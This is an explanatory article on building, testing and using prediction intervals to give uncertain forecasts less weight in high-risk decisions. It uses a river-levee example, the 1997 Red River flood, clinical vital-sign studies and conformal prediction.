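# Using prediction intervals to give uncertain predictions less weight in high-risk decisions

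## What a prediction interval says and how it can limit reliance on a prediction

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future observed value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Most predictive models, from simple regressions to neural networks, return a single best guess, and two identical guesses can have very different likely errors. The width of the interval indicates how large the error is likely to be, so people can rely less on the more uncertain predictions.

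In an invented example, a model forecasts the peak level of a river behind a 5.0 m levee. On day A it forecasts a peak of 4.2 m, with a 90% interval from 3.6 to 4.8 m. On day B it forecasts 4.2 m again, but the interval runs from 2.85 to 5.55 m. Someone who sees only the point forecast of 4.2 m will treat the two days alike, but the upper end of the interval is 20 cm below the top of the levee on day A and 55 cm above it on day B.

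Suppose the model's errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The chance of a peak above 5.0 m is then about 1.4% on day A and 16% on day B. Suppose also that a flood costs €1 million and that a sandbag crew, which would prevent it, costs €50,000. These amounts are losses, meaning numbers for how bad an error or an action turns out to be, given the true outcome. Doing nothing has an expected loss of about €14,000 on day A and €165,000 on day B, so the crew should go out only on day B.

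The decision depends on whether the interval includes values that would call for a different choice, not on its width alone. Behind a 6.0 m levee, day B would be no more dangerous than day A is behind the 5.0 m one, and the crew could stay at home on both days.

### Coverage and width

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. A true value outside its interval is a miss, and α is the miss rate the user is willing to tolerate, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1. Width is the upper end of an interval minus its lower end, 1.2 m on day A and 2.7 m on day B. It is easy to improve either coverage or width by making the other worse. An interval from 0 to 100 m would cover every peak the river will ever have but would be useless to the crew, so comparing widths is meaningful only when the intervals have similar coverage.

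A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which is a range for an average. Suppose the records hold 100 earlier days with the same rainfall and upstream flow as day A, and their peaks scatter around 4.2 m with a standard deviation σ of 0.365 m. The average of n observations has a standard error of σ/√n, so the 90% confidence interval for the average peak extends 1.645 × 0.0365 m, or 6 cm, to either side, from 4.14 to 4.26 m. The next peak is subject to the same scatter, so the error in predicting it has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/n). This gives a 90% prediction interval of about 60 cm to either side, the interval of day A. With more data, the confidence interval shrinks toward zero, but the prediction interval can never become narrower than the scatter allows. The levee has to hold back the next peak, so a planner who took 4.14 to 4.26 m as the range for that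 peak would be badly overconfident. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. Weytjens (2025), in *Uncertainty*, a textbook chapter on machine learning for business, uses "confidence interval" for the range around a single prediction.

Outcomes can fall outside a prediction interval. Even if a 90% interval for a daily forecast works as intended, it misses on about 36 days a year. The US National Weather Service now publishes ranges of river levels for the coming ten days, and its *New Short Term Probabilistic River Forecast Guidance* warns readers that the crest could exceed the highest one shown. The tolerable number of misses depends on their consequences, and 90% is a rather low standard for a city on a river. In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) forecast upper limits for the daily flow of the Aare in Bern, a river with a history of damaging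 floods. Over their 38 years of test data, the flow should exceed an 80% limit on 2,776 days and a 99.99% limit on 1.4 days.

It also matters which side the misses fall on. A central 90% interval should miss 5% of the time above and 5% below, but overall coverage can look tolerable even when one side is much worse than the other. *Nonnegativity Shapes Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) scores the two sides separately for river flow in 35 Iowa catchments. Several of the constructions it compares missed low flows on 14 to 29% of days, when the intended rate was 5% or less, and another missed too many high flows. A farmer who irrigates from the river would worry about the low misses, while the levee crew cares only about the high ones. That is why Pasche and colleagues used one-sided intervals, which run from the lowest possible flow up to a limit and put the whole allowed miss rate on the dangerous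 side.

### Coverage on average and coverage for one kind of case

Suppose the river has 350 calm days and 15 storm days in a year. If the intervals contain the true value on 329 of the calm days and on none of the storm days, their coverage is 329/365, or about 90%. The stated figure is correct, but the intervals fail on all the days that matter. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's 95% intervals could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients to bring the average up to 95%.

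Written out, average (or marginal) coverage requires

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome and C(X) for the interval. Conditional coverage is the stronger requirement

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for practically every x,

that is, the stated probability holds for each kind of day or patient separately.

A patient or a levee crew would want conditional coverage, but no method can guarantee it without assumptions about the data. When inputs vary continuously, a finite data set cannot establish anything certain about the outcome at one exact x, since the outcome could behave quite differently there than at neighboring points. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that any method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected width. They then examine a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth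 of all cases. A crude way to meet it is to issue 99.5% intervals for everybody, because a group with a 10% share and more than 5% misses would alone push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. These intervals are very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better as long as the requirement covers every conceivable group of that size. Guarantees become practical when the user restricts the groups in advance, for instance to patients similar to the one at hand.

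An interval's coverage for a particular group can be far from its average coverage. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, a 2026 paper that forecasts births per woman, reports that its neural model's 95% intervals came close to their stated coverage on average across populations. They contained every observation in 57% of populations, but fewer than 80% of observations in 6% of populations. Some of that spread would probably appear even with perfect intervals, because a forecast that goes wrong early tends to stay wrong for years. Still, the average is a poor guide for a planner in a population with low coverage. For the levee, misses on storm days should therefore be counted separately.

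### Where the uncertainty comes from

Noise (aleatoric) uncertainty is variation in the outcome that the inputs cannot explain. Two days with the same rainfall and upstream flow can have different peaks because of wind or debris under a bridge. Model (epistemic) uncertainty arises when the training data do not fully determine the prediction. For a storm heavier than any in the training data, many curves fit the earlier storms equally well but give different peaks for this one.

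Forecasts for the Red River of the North at East Grand Forks, Minnesota, had both noise uncertainty and model uncertainty in 1997. Forecasters there predicted the flow and then converted it into a level with a rating curve, a graph of level against flow drawn from past measurements. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, part of its review of that year's flood, a flow of 30,000 cubic feet per second had historically occurred with levels between 36 and 40 feet, and downstream ice widened the spread to 6 feet that spring. For a forecaster who knows only the flow, this spread is noise uncertainty. Model uncertainty arose when the flood exceeded the measured part of the curve and the forecasting software extended it by logarithmic extrapolation.

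More data of the same kind reduces model uncertainty but not noise uncertainty. However, what counts as noise depends on the model's inputs. A forecaster who added ice cover to the model would explain part of the spread that had previously counted as noise. Weytjens gives the example of a die roll, which is random only to someone who doesn't know the exact force and angle of the throw.

Weytjens argues that total uncertainty usually matters most for the decision. A self-driving car should hand control back to the driver whether the uncertainty comes from an unfamiliar object or sudden snow. But intervals should be trusted less where model uncertainty dominates, because past errors give little information about conditions that have never occurred. Weytjens illustrates this with an invented regression of luxury spending on income. The training data stop at an income of €150,000. Spending levels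 off above that point, but the predictions and their intervals continue along the same straight line.

A prediction interval tends to be too narrow if it ignores noise in the data, meaning errors in the recorded inputs or outcomes. For example, a gauge clogged with leaves might read 10 cm too low. In 1997 the National Weather Service fed its estimates of the water held in snow into the river model as "perfect" data, without accounting for possible bias or variance.

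Drift is change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. If builders narrow the floodplain, the same rain produces a higher peak, and the model's past errors are no longer a reliable guide to its current ones. Pasche and colleagues knew of a major shift in the Aare data and left out all observations after 1999 because of it. However, Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief on uncertainty in machine learning, warn that users often cannot detect that new data have stopped resembling the old.

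### What makes a prediction high-risk

A prediction is high-risk if acting on it when it is wrong would do serious harm, if an error in one direction would do far more harm than an error in the other, or if nobody can reverse the action in time. The term also has a legal meaning under the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* text, it covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, and need third-party assessment under listed EU laws. It also covers AI systems for the uses listed in Annex III, with exceptions for those that pose no significant risk of harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the corresponding rules to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to the products from 2 August 2028.

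The 1997 flood was high-risk in the ordinary sense. Weeks ahead, the National Weather Service issued an outlook of 49 feet for East Grand Forks, but the river crested at 54.35 feet. The agency's *Executive Summary* puts the damage in and around Grand Forks and East Grand Forks at $3.6 billion. Unnecessary work on the levees would have cost a small fraction of that.

The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* chapter reports that the agency's interviews afterwards found people had read the forecasts in incompatible ways. Some took a forecast crest as certain and others as a maximum. The outlook contained two values, a lower one that assumed no further rain or snow and a higher one that assumed a normal amount. Many users took these for the minimum and the maximum, although the river had equaled or exceeded the higher value in 6 of 12 outlooks since 1980. The figure of 49 feet reassured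 people because it was only 0.2 foot above a record flood that the city had survived. Then, between April 14 and 18, the forecast rose from 50 to 54 feet in steps of a foot or less. Each step prompted the crews to prepare for "just one more foot", until it was too late to move resources to the places they could still have saved.

A prediction interval would have made it harder to treat 49 feet as a maximum. But an interval sized from earlier, smaller floods might well have stopped short of 54 feet, for the same reason the rating curve failed. Users also disagreed about what they wanted: some asked for a single best estimate, some wanted a range only if it was narrow, and some said they would look only at the highest value.

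US practice has since moved toward ranges. NOAA's *Short-term Probabilistic Guidance Product* shows the chance that a river will exceed each flood level. The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the Hydrologic Ensemble Forecast Service (HEFS) to version 1.1* (2026) scheduled the latest version of the underlying system for all 13 River Forecast Centers by June 15, 2026.

### Three ways to withhold weight

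The most drastic response to a wide interval is abstention, in which the user withholds the prediction and passes the case to a person, another test or a default action. On day B, the crew would not receive the forecast of 4.2 m, and the engineer on duty would decide from the upstream gauges. This works only if the engineer has better information than the forecast and enough time to use it. Abstention also needs a rule for which predictions to withhold, and a strict rule leaves the engineer to decide most cases.

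A milder response is to blend the prediction with a fallback, such as the seasonal average, and give the prediction less weight when its interval is wide. If the seasonal average is 3.2 m and the model gets a weight of 0.9 on day A and 0.6 on day B, the blended forecasts are 4.1 and 3.8 m. This is a problem for a levee, because day B, the more dangerous day, now has the lower forecast. Blending can reduce the average error and still be unsuitable when only high peaks do harm, at least if the user looks only at the blended forecast.

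The remaining option is to leave the prediction unchanged and choose an action that is safe across the whole interval. On day A, the existing levee is high enough. On day B, the crew would put up temporary barriers to 5.6 m, which would hold back every peak in the interval. The barriers would turn out to be unnecessary on about 84% of such days, and a peak above the interval would still overtop them.

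All three depend on trustworthy intervals. Rudner and Toner caution that uncertainty estimates can create a false sense of confidence. If the interval on day B were too narrow, for example, the crew would be sent home. The first step is to build an interval, since many models do not supply one. The second is to correct the interval and test it on cases the model has not seen. The main tool for this is conformal prediction, a method that sizes intervals from past errors. Only then does it make sense to decide how much less weight to give a prediction with a wide interval, and which of the three means to use. After that, the intervals need maintenance for as long as anyone relies on them, because gauges fail and rivers change.

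## Getting an interval out of a model

Linear regression supplies a prediction interval along with its point prediction. For a new case with inputs x, the interval is

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x),

where ŷ is the point prediction, s is the standard deviation of the model's errors, X is the table of training inputs, and t is about 1.645 for a 90% interval when data are plentiful. The 1 under the square root accounts for noise uncertainty. The term after it accounts for model uncertainty and grows as x moves away from the bulk of the training data. All this holds only if the relation is linear and the noise is normal and equally large everywhere. When Weytjens lets the noise grow with income in the luxury-spending example, the intervals become too wide for people with low incomes.

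Neural networks and large collections of decision trees can fit more complicated relationships, but they have no such formula. Users can instead train the model to predict the two ends of the interval as quantiles, have it predict its own variance, compare the forecasts of several models, or train a network directly on the width and coverage of its intervals.

### Quantile regression

A quantile is a value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability. On day A in the invented river example, the peak has a 95% chance of staying below 4.8 m and a 5% chance of staying below 3.6 m. A model that predicts these two quantiles produces a 90% interval without any assumption about the shape of the distribution between them.

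The training uses the pinball loss. He and Chiang (2025), in *Simultaneous forecasting of vital sign trajectories in the ICU*, write it as

L(y, ŷ) = q · max(0, y − ŷ) + (1 − q) · max(0, ŷ − y),

where q is the desired quantile, y the outcome and ŷ the forecast. For q = 0.95, every meter by which the forecast is too low costs 0.95, and every meter by which it is too high costs 0.05. Forecasting too low is therefore 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as expensive. If the forecast is 4.8 m, a peak of 5.0 m costs 0.19 and a peak of 4.6 m costs 0.01.

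Suppose the model raises its forecast by 1 cm. The loss falls by 0.95 cm if the peak is above the forecast and rises by 0.05 cm if it is below. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the average loss as long as the peak exceeds the forecast more than 5% of the time. The loss is lowest when 5% of peaks are above the forecast and 95% are below it, which makes the forecast the 95% quantile. With q = 0.5, the loss penalizes forecasts that are too high and too low equally, so the result is the median.

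He and Chiang trained a single network to forecast the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of five vital signs, including blood pressure and pulse, which gives an 80% interval for each. They used the records of 9,638 intensive-care patients, with 18.75 hours of history to forecast the next 6.25 hours. Many measurements were missing, so they filled each gap with the last recorded value. They left these values out of the loss, which is sensible because repeated readings make a patient look steadier than they really are. Training took six hours on two graphics processors. When they applied the network to 35,286 patients at another institution, a smaller share of the true values fell inside the intervals.

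Quantile regression describes how outcomes scatter around the prediction, which is noise uncertainty, but it leaves out model uncertainty. It also needs a lot of data, because few cases lie near the extreme quantiles. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, fitted 95% intervals to 154 measurements of the water resistance of yacht hulls. Only about four of those can lie below the 2.5% quantile and about four above the 97.5% quantile. The intervals from boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, covered 68% of new measurements from the same range of speeds.

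The predicted quantiles can cross, which puts the lower end of the interval above the upper end. Sorting the outputs, as Lawal and colleagues did for their quantile network, fixes this minor problem.

### A network that predicts its own variance

Another option is to give the network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and train it with the Gaussian loss

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ².

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the normal density, so a low loss means the network gave the actual outcome a high probability. The first term penalizes a variance that is too small for the error, and the second penalizes one that is too large. Suppose a forecast of the river is off by 0.5 m. If the network predicted σ = 0.1 m, the loss is 10.2. With σ = 2 m it is 0.72, and with σ = 0.5 m it is −0.19, the lowest possible for this error. Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest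 when σ² equals their average squared error. Dividing by σ² also gives noisy training cases less influence on μ.

The 90% interval is μ ± 1.645σ. Day A corresponds to σ = 0.365 m and day B to σ = 0.82 m. Predicting σ as well as μ adds very little computing, and the two are easier to learn from limited data than the extreme quantiles of an unknown distribution. But the interval is symmetric, while rare floods usually rise much further above the typical peak than weak ones fall below it. A normal distribution can therefore put the upper end too low and understate the danger to the levee.

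Like quantile regression, the method captures only uncertainty from noise. A flexible network can also fit its training cases almost exactly. Its errors on those cases are then tiny, so it learns a variance that is too small for new cases.

### Ensembles and dropout

One way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train it several times and measure how much the copies disagree. A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often five, that have the same design but start with different random weights and are trained on the cases in a different order. The networks give similar forecasts where the training data determine the answer, but they may disagree about a storm unlike any in the records.

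If each member predicts a mean and a variance, the two kinds of uncertainty add up:

total variance = variance of the members' means + average of their predicted variances.

Suppose five members forecast river peaks of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4 m. Their mean is 4.2 m, and the squared deviations from it are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.02. If the average noise variance is 0.09, the total variance is 0.11 and the standard deviation is √0.11 = 0.33 m. The 90% interval is 4.2 ± 0.55 m.

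An interval based only on the members' disagreement would be 4.2 ± 0.23 m. Because it leaves out the noise, it would contain the peak only about half the time, even if every number in the example were right. For an unusual storm, the members might forecast 3.6, 3.9, 4.2, 4.5 and 4.8 m. The point forecast and the noise would be the same as before, but the full interval would widen to ±0.85 m.

Dropout can produce a set of different forecasts from a network trained only once, while an ensemble of five needs five trainings. It switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, originally to keep the network from depending too heavily on any of them. If the user leaves it on when making predictions, each run gives a slightly different forecast, and the user can treat the runs like members of an ensemble. Lawal and colleagues used 100 runs per prediction. The repeated runs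 are fast enough for a daily river forecast but can be too slow for a system that must respond immediately.

Both methods measure disagreement among models that have a lot in common. Lawal and colleagues point out that networks built from the most common type of unit continue in straight lines beyond the training data, and that the members of an ensemble may happen to continue in the same direction. The amount of disagreement also depends on the design, since a higher dropout rate generally widens the spread without adding any information about the river.

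### Networks trained for narrow intervals with enough coverage

A network can also output the two ends of the interval and learn from a loss that combines width and coverage. Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting*, use a cost function from earlier work on training such networks, although they use it only to score finished intervals. For 95% intervals it is

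cost = average width + average distance of misses + 1000 × (0.951 − coverage)².

The cost function expresses width and distance as fractions of the outcome's range, and the target includes a margin of 0.1 percentage points. If coverage is 90%, the last term is 2.6, which adds as much as widening every interval by 2.6 times the range of outcomes. At 94% coverage it is 0.12, so width starts to matter once coverage is close to the target. At 100% coverage it is 2.4, so making every interval very wide does not avoid the penalty.

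This loss rewards what users say they want and assumes neither symmetry nor a normal distribution. But training with it is awkward because coverage is a count of the outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Moving the end of an interval slightly usually leaves that count unchanged, so the ordinary training algorithm gets no signal about which way to move it. Developers need a smooth approximation of the count or a different search method.

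A more serious problem for high-risk uses is that the penalty applies to average coverage. A model may reach 95% with the narrowest intervals by failing to cover the outcomes on some storm days, which would need very wide intervals.

A loss that scores each case separately avoids this. Lawal and colleagues tuned their models with the Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, multiplied by 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% interval. The interval of day A is 1.2 m wide, so a peak of 5.0 m, which is 0.2 m above the interval, would score 1.2 + 20 × 0.2 = 5.2. For a 90% interval, the Winkler score equals 20 times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, so training a network on it is quantile regression.

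### A clinical case: forecasting vital signs

Wang and colleagues started from networks that forecast a single value for each vital sign. To estimate how unfamiliar a patient's data were, they trained a second network to reconstruct the original inputs from the forecasting network's internal features. Both networks had learned from the same patients, so the researchers expected a poor reconstruction to indicate unfamiliar data and a larger forecast error. Like ensemble disagreement, the reconstruction error mainly indicates model uncertainty, but computing it takes only one run.

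The researchers then used a calibration set in two ways to convert reconstruction errors into an interval in units such as beats per minute. The nearest-neighbor method finds calibration cases with reconstruction errors similar to the new case's and sets the interval from roughly the 95th percentile of those cases' forecast errors. The Gaussian copula method converts both kinds of error to a normal scale, fits a joint normal distribution, and calculates the 95th percentile of the forecast error given the new case's reconstruction errors.

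The researchers tested 95% intervals on two sets of intensive-care records. The MIMIC records had readings every minute, which the network used to forecast six vital signs up to three minutes ahead. The PhysioNet records had hourly readings of five vital signs from 2,485 patients, which it used to forecast up to three hours ahead. For comparison, the researchers also scaled the intervals by other uncertainty estimates, including dropout with ten runs, and by a single total of the reconstruction errors.

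On MIMIC, the two new methods had coverage closest to 95%, but their intervals were slightly wider. On PhysioNet, the copula method again had better coverage than the intervals based on the total, and it had the narrowest intervals. The nearest-neighbor method did worse there, probably because the calibration set had only 1,244 cases. The researchers used 80 neighbors. The usual rule of thumb would have selected 35, and a 95% interval would then have depended on the largest of 35 errors.

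Keeping the reconstruction errors separate for each input seems to have helped. In one PhysioNet patient, the interval based on the total error missed a sudden drop in systolic blood pressure that both new methods covered. Adding up the errors across all vital signs can hide an unusual value in one of them.

The evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests. MIMIC provided 12,032 test cases, but they came from only about 11 people, a fifth of the 57 patients who had all six signs. Wang and colleagues also show coverage and width only as heatmaps, rescaled within each forecast horizon, so a clinician can see which method did better but not whether its 95% intervals covered 94% of outcomes or 80%. The uncertainty estimates were only moderately informative. On MIMIC, the correlation between reconstruction error and actual forecast error was 0.43 one minute ahead and 0.37 three minutes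 ahead. For dropout, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.12.

### How the methods compare

Lawal and colleagues ran a broader comparison on seven engineering datasets, which range from concrete strength to the remaining life of jet engines. They used each method to produce 95% intervals and tested these first on randomly held-out cases from familiar conditions. They then tested them on harder cases, which had values beyond the training range in five datasets and involved a new engine fault or a new season in the other two. The table gives averages over the seven datasets, with interval width as a share of the outcome's range.

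| Method | Coverage, familiar conditions | Coverage, new conditions | Width, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with pinball loss | 81% | 48% | 25% |
| Network with pinball loss | 90% | 46% | 27% |
| Boosted trees that predict mean and variance | 88% | 40% | 15% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Dropout, 100 runs | 96% | 65% | 31% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 56% |

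The Gaussian process, in the last row, is a classical alternative for small datasets. It averages over many smooth curves that fit the data, and its intervals widen with distance from the training cases. Exact computation grows with the cube of the number of cases. How fast the intervals widen depends on the model's settings. On data from a ship's gas turbine, one setting produced intervals that covered every outcome but were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes.

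In familiar conditions, the methods that include model uncertainty came closer to 95% coverage than most of those that model only noise. None was reliable in new conditions. Tree-based models failed because a tree keeps returning the same prediction and interval beyond the last value in the training data. After training on buildings with glazing of up to 25%, a tree-based quantile model predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² for buildings with 40%, the same as for 25%. The actual average was 25.4 kWh/m², and the intervals covered 2% of cases.

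The ensemble continued the trend to 24.5 kWh/m². Across the datasets, its intervals still tended to be wider where its errors in new conditions were larger (the median rank correlation was 0.65), but they were much too narrow. Disagreement among its members was better for identifying the riskiest predictions, and so perhaps for choosing which to withhold, than for estimating how large the errors would be.

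Pretrained tabular models are a newer option. These networks take a table of labelled cases and the new case, and make a prediction without further training. Many output a whole distribution, from which the user can read off any quantile. In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these models with networks and boosted trees trained on the pinball loss, using 81 regression datasets. Each model had at most 5,000 training cases.

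The pretrained models' 90% intervals had close to 90% coverage on average and were comparatively narrow. Zhao and colleagues also searched for the range of a single input in which coverage was worst, then measured coverage in that range on other test cases. They added the gap between this coverage and 90% to the gap between average coverage and 90%. The median total was 5 to 6 percentage points for the pretrained models, 11 for the networks, 35 for boosted trees with standard settings, and 24 for tuned boosted trees. The trees may do better in ordinary use, since in the benchmark they had to fit 199 quantiles with limited training. But Lawal and colleagues also found that boosted trees fell well short of their stated coverage.

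The pretrained models' intervals still contained the true value less often in the worst range than on average. Averaging 32 runs of a model instead of using one improved the overall score of the forecast distribution for all seven models, but a direct measure of whether the stated probabilities were right improved for only three. The benchmark excluded time series, so the pretrained time-series models a river forecaster might use may not have equally good intervals.

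A quantile from a pretrained model is itself an estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) examines intervals around the quantile that show how far off it might be. The standard bootstrap, which repeats the prediction on random resamples of the training data, usually gave intervals that were too narrow because it does not account for systematic error in the estimate.

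### Choosing a method

| Method | Data | Computing cost | Uncertainty it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | Many cases, especially for extreme quantiles; any shape of distribution | Low; one model or one per quantile | Noise |
| Network that predicts its variance | Fewer cases may suffice if errors are roughly normal | Low; one extra output | Noise |
| Ensemble of variance networks | As for one variance network | About five times the training and prediction cost | Noise and part of model uncertainty |
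| Dropout with a variance output | As for one variance network | One training, 10 to 100 runs per prediction | Noise and part of model uncertainty |
| Network trained on width and coverage | Many cases, since each training step must estimate coverage | One model, but harder to train | Noise |
| Pretrained tabular model | Up to 5,000 training cases in the tests by Zhao and colleagues; not tested there on time series | No training by the user; a large network at each prediction | Both in principle, without separating them |

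For the river, the best starting point is probably an ensemble of networks that predict quantiles or variances. Making one forecast a day leaves enough time to run five networks, and the most dangerous storms are the least like those in the training data. A hospital with a table of measurements from a few hundred patients might start with a pretrained model.

None of these methods guarantees coverage on new data. A loss can reward coverage only on the training cases, where a flexible model usually makes smaller errors than on new ones. The Gaussian loss also assumes that the distribution is Gaussian, and the members of an ensemble can all make the same error. A guarantee requires a further correction using held-out cases, and it holds only if new cases resemble them.

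A model's 90% intervals can cover far fewer than 90% of outcomes, and the shortfall becomes clear only when the misses are counted. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* compares four models' 90% intervals for inflammation in elderly burns patients, using a held-out group of 123. The newly proposed model's intervals covered 87.2% of outcomes. Those of two other neural networks covered 80.4% and 76.8%, and those of a linear statistical model covered 63.4%.

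## Correcting and testing the interval on held-out cases

Conformal prediction corrects this kind of shortfall by using the model's errors on a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases that the model did not train on. The most common version is called split conformal prediction because it splits the data into training and calibration sets. It works with any model, even one that gives only a point forecast.

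### Split conformal prediction step by step

The user first trains the model on part of the data and makes no further changes to it. To get intervals with a miss rate of α, the user then follows three steps:

1. Apply the model to the n calibration cases and give each one a score for how far off the forecast was. The simplest score is the absolute error, |y − ŷ|.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this score q.
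3. For each new case, report the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

In the invented river example, suppose the calibration set contains 19 earlier peaks. For a 90% interval, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the four largest errors are 0.48, 0.54, 0.60 and 0.85 m, the 18th smallest error is 0.60 m. A forecast of 4.2 m then has an interval of 3.6 to 4.8 m, as on day A.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new case might have the largest error of all. With 20 calibration peaks, taking 90% of 20 would give the 18th smallest error, and the interval would contain a new peak with a probability of only 18/21, or 86%. The formula gives the 19th smallest error, which raises the probability to 19/21, or 90.5%.

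With only 8 calibration cases, k is 9. There is no ninth score, so the interval is infinitely wide. A finite 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases. A 95% interval needs 19, as *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) notes, and a 99% interval needs 99. For the 99.99% limit that Pasche and colleagues forecast for the Aare, this method would need 9,999 daily observations, or 27 years of records, for calibration alone.

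An older version, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration. In principle, the user must then retrain the model for every possible outcome of the new case, which is rarely practical.

### Why the guarantee holds

If the 19 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The new forecast's error, though still unknown, is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 when the 20 errors are sorted from smallest to largest, assuming no ties.

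The new peak lies inside the interval exactly when the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error. In that case, at most 17 calibration errors are smaller than the new one, so its rank is 18 or lower. Otherwise at least 18 are smaller, and its rank is 19 or 20. The probability that its rank is 18 or lower is 18/20, or 90%.

The same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1) for any number of cases and any miss rate. Rounding up adds less than one rank, so

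1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper limit assumes no ties. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) emphasize that the lower limit holds for any model, however bad, and any distribution of the data. A poor model has large calibration errors and so gets wide intervals. Even if the scores were random noise, the intervals would have the promised coverage but be useless.

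The argument uses exchangeability only for the claim that all ranks are equally likely. This claim fails if the model was trained on some of the calibration cases, because its errors on them are probably smaller than on new cases. It also fails if the calibration peaks all come from dry summers and the new peak comes from a spring flood. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) expresses exchangeability as each of the n + 1 cases having a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the new one, and drift makes these chances unequal.

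### Scaling the errors by a predicted spread

With absolute errors as scores, every interval has the same width. The forecast on day B is also 4.2 m, so it would get the same interval as the forecast on day A, even if it is much less certain. Average coverage could still be 90%, with too many misses on days like B and too few on days like A.

A different score avoids this. Let u(x) be a number that is larger when the model is less certain, such as a predicted standard deviation or the disagreement within an ensemble. The score becomes

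s = |y − ŷ| / u(x),

and the interval for a new case is ŷ ± q · u(x). The rank argument still applies, because it works for any score that the user computes in the same way for every case.

Suppose the 18th smallest of the 19 scaled errors is 1.5, and the model predicts a spread of 0.4 m on day A and 0.9 m on day B. The interval for day A extends 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 m to either side of the forecast, from 3.6 to 4.8 m. The interval for day B extends 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 m to either side, from 2.85 to 5.55 m.

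The threshold of 1.5 also indicates how accurate the predicted spreads were. If they had been accurate standard deviations of normal errors, the threshold would have been close to 1.645, so these spreads were about 10% too large. A threshold of 3.3 would mean that they were only half as large as they should have been. Calibration corrects all intervals by the same factor, so it cannot help if the model confuses easy days with hard ones. If the model had predicted a spread of 0.4 m for day B, that day would still get the narrow interval.

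Users often obtain u(x) by training a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out that this second model learns from errors on the training data, so it tends to predict spreads that are too small, as does a network that predicts its own variance. Calibration compensates by setting a high threshold, but the widths still adapt poorly to the difficulty of each case. If the noise is equally large everywhere, scaling by u(x) makes the intervals wider than using plain absolute errors would, probably because u(x) adds random variation. Adding a constant to u(x) can help by preventing a tiny predicted spread from producing an enormous score.

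### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano and colleagues proposed starting from quantile regression, with a predicted lower end L(x) and upper end U(x). The score is

s = max(L(x) − y, y − U(x)).

If the outcome falls outside the predicted interval, the score is its distance from the nearest end. If it falls inside, the score is minus that distance. For a predicted interval from 3.7 to 4.7 m, a peak of 4.9 m has a score of 0.2 m, and a peak of 4.5 m has a score of −0.2 m.

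The user again takes the k-th smallest score q and reports the interval from L(x) − q to U(x) + q. With q = 0.1 m, the interval from 3.7 to 4.7 m becomes 3.6 to 4.8 m, and the predicted interval for day B, from 2.95 to 5.45 m, becomes 2.85 to 5.55 m. If the original intervals were too wide, q is negative and narrows them. Every interval's width changes by the same number of meters, whereas scaling by a predicted spread changes every width by the same factor.

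Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 public datasets, randomly splitting each into training and test cases 20 times. The table shows their results for neural networks and 90% intervals, with widths given as multiples of the average absolute outcome.

| Method | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, absolute errors | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Split conformal, errors scaled by predicted spread | 1.81 | 90.0% |
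| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.1% |
| Quantile regression without correction | 1.49 | 88.5% |

Conformalized quantile regression had narrower intervals than both other conformal methods on 10 of the 11 datasets. Its intervals were also narrower than the uncorrected network's, which is surprising because that network trained on all the available data, while the conformal methods had to set half of it aside. The difference arose partly because Romano and colleagues also tuned which quantiles the corrected model should predict. The random splits made the cases exchangeable, as the guarantee assumes, so the experiment confirms the guarantee under that assumption but doesn't show how often the assumption holds in practice.

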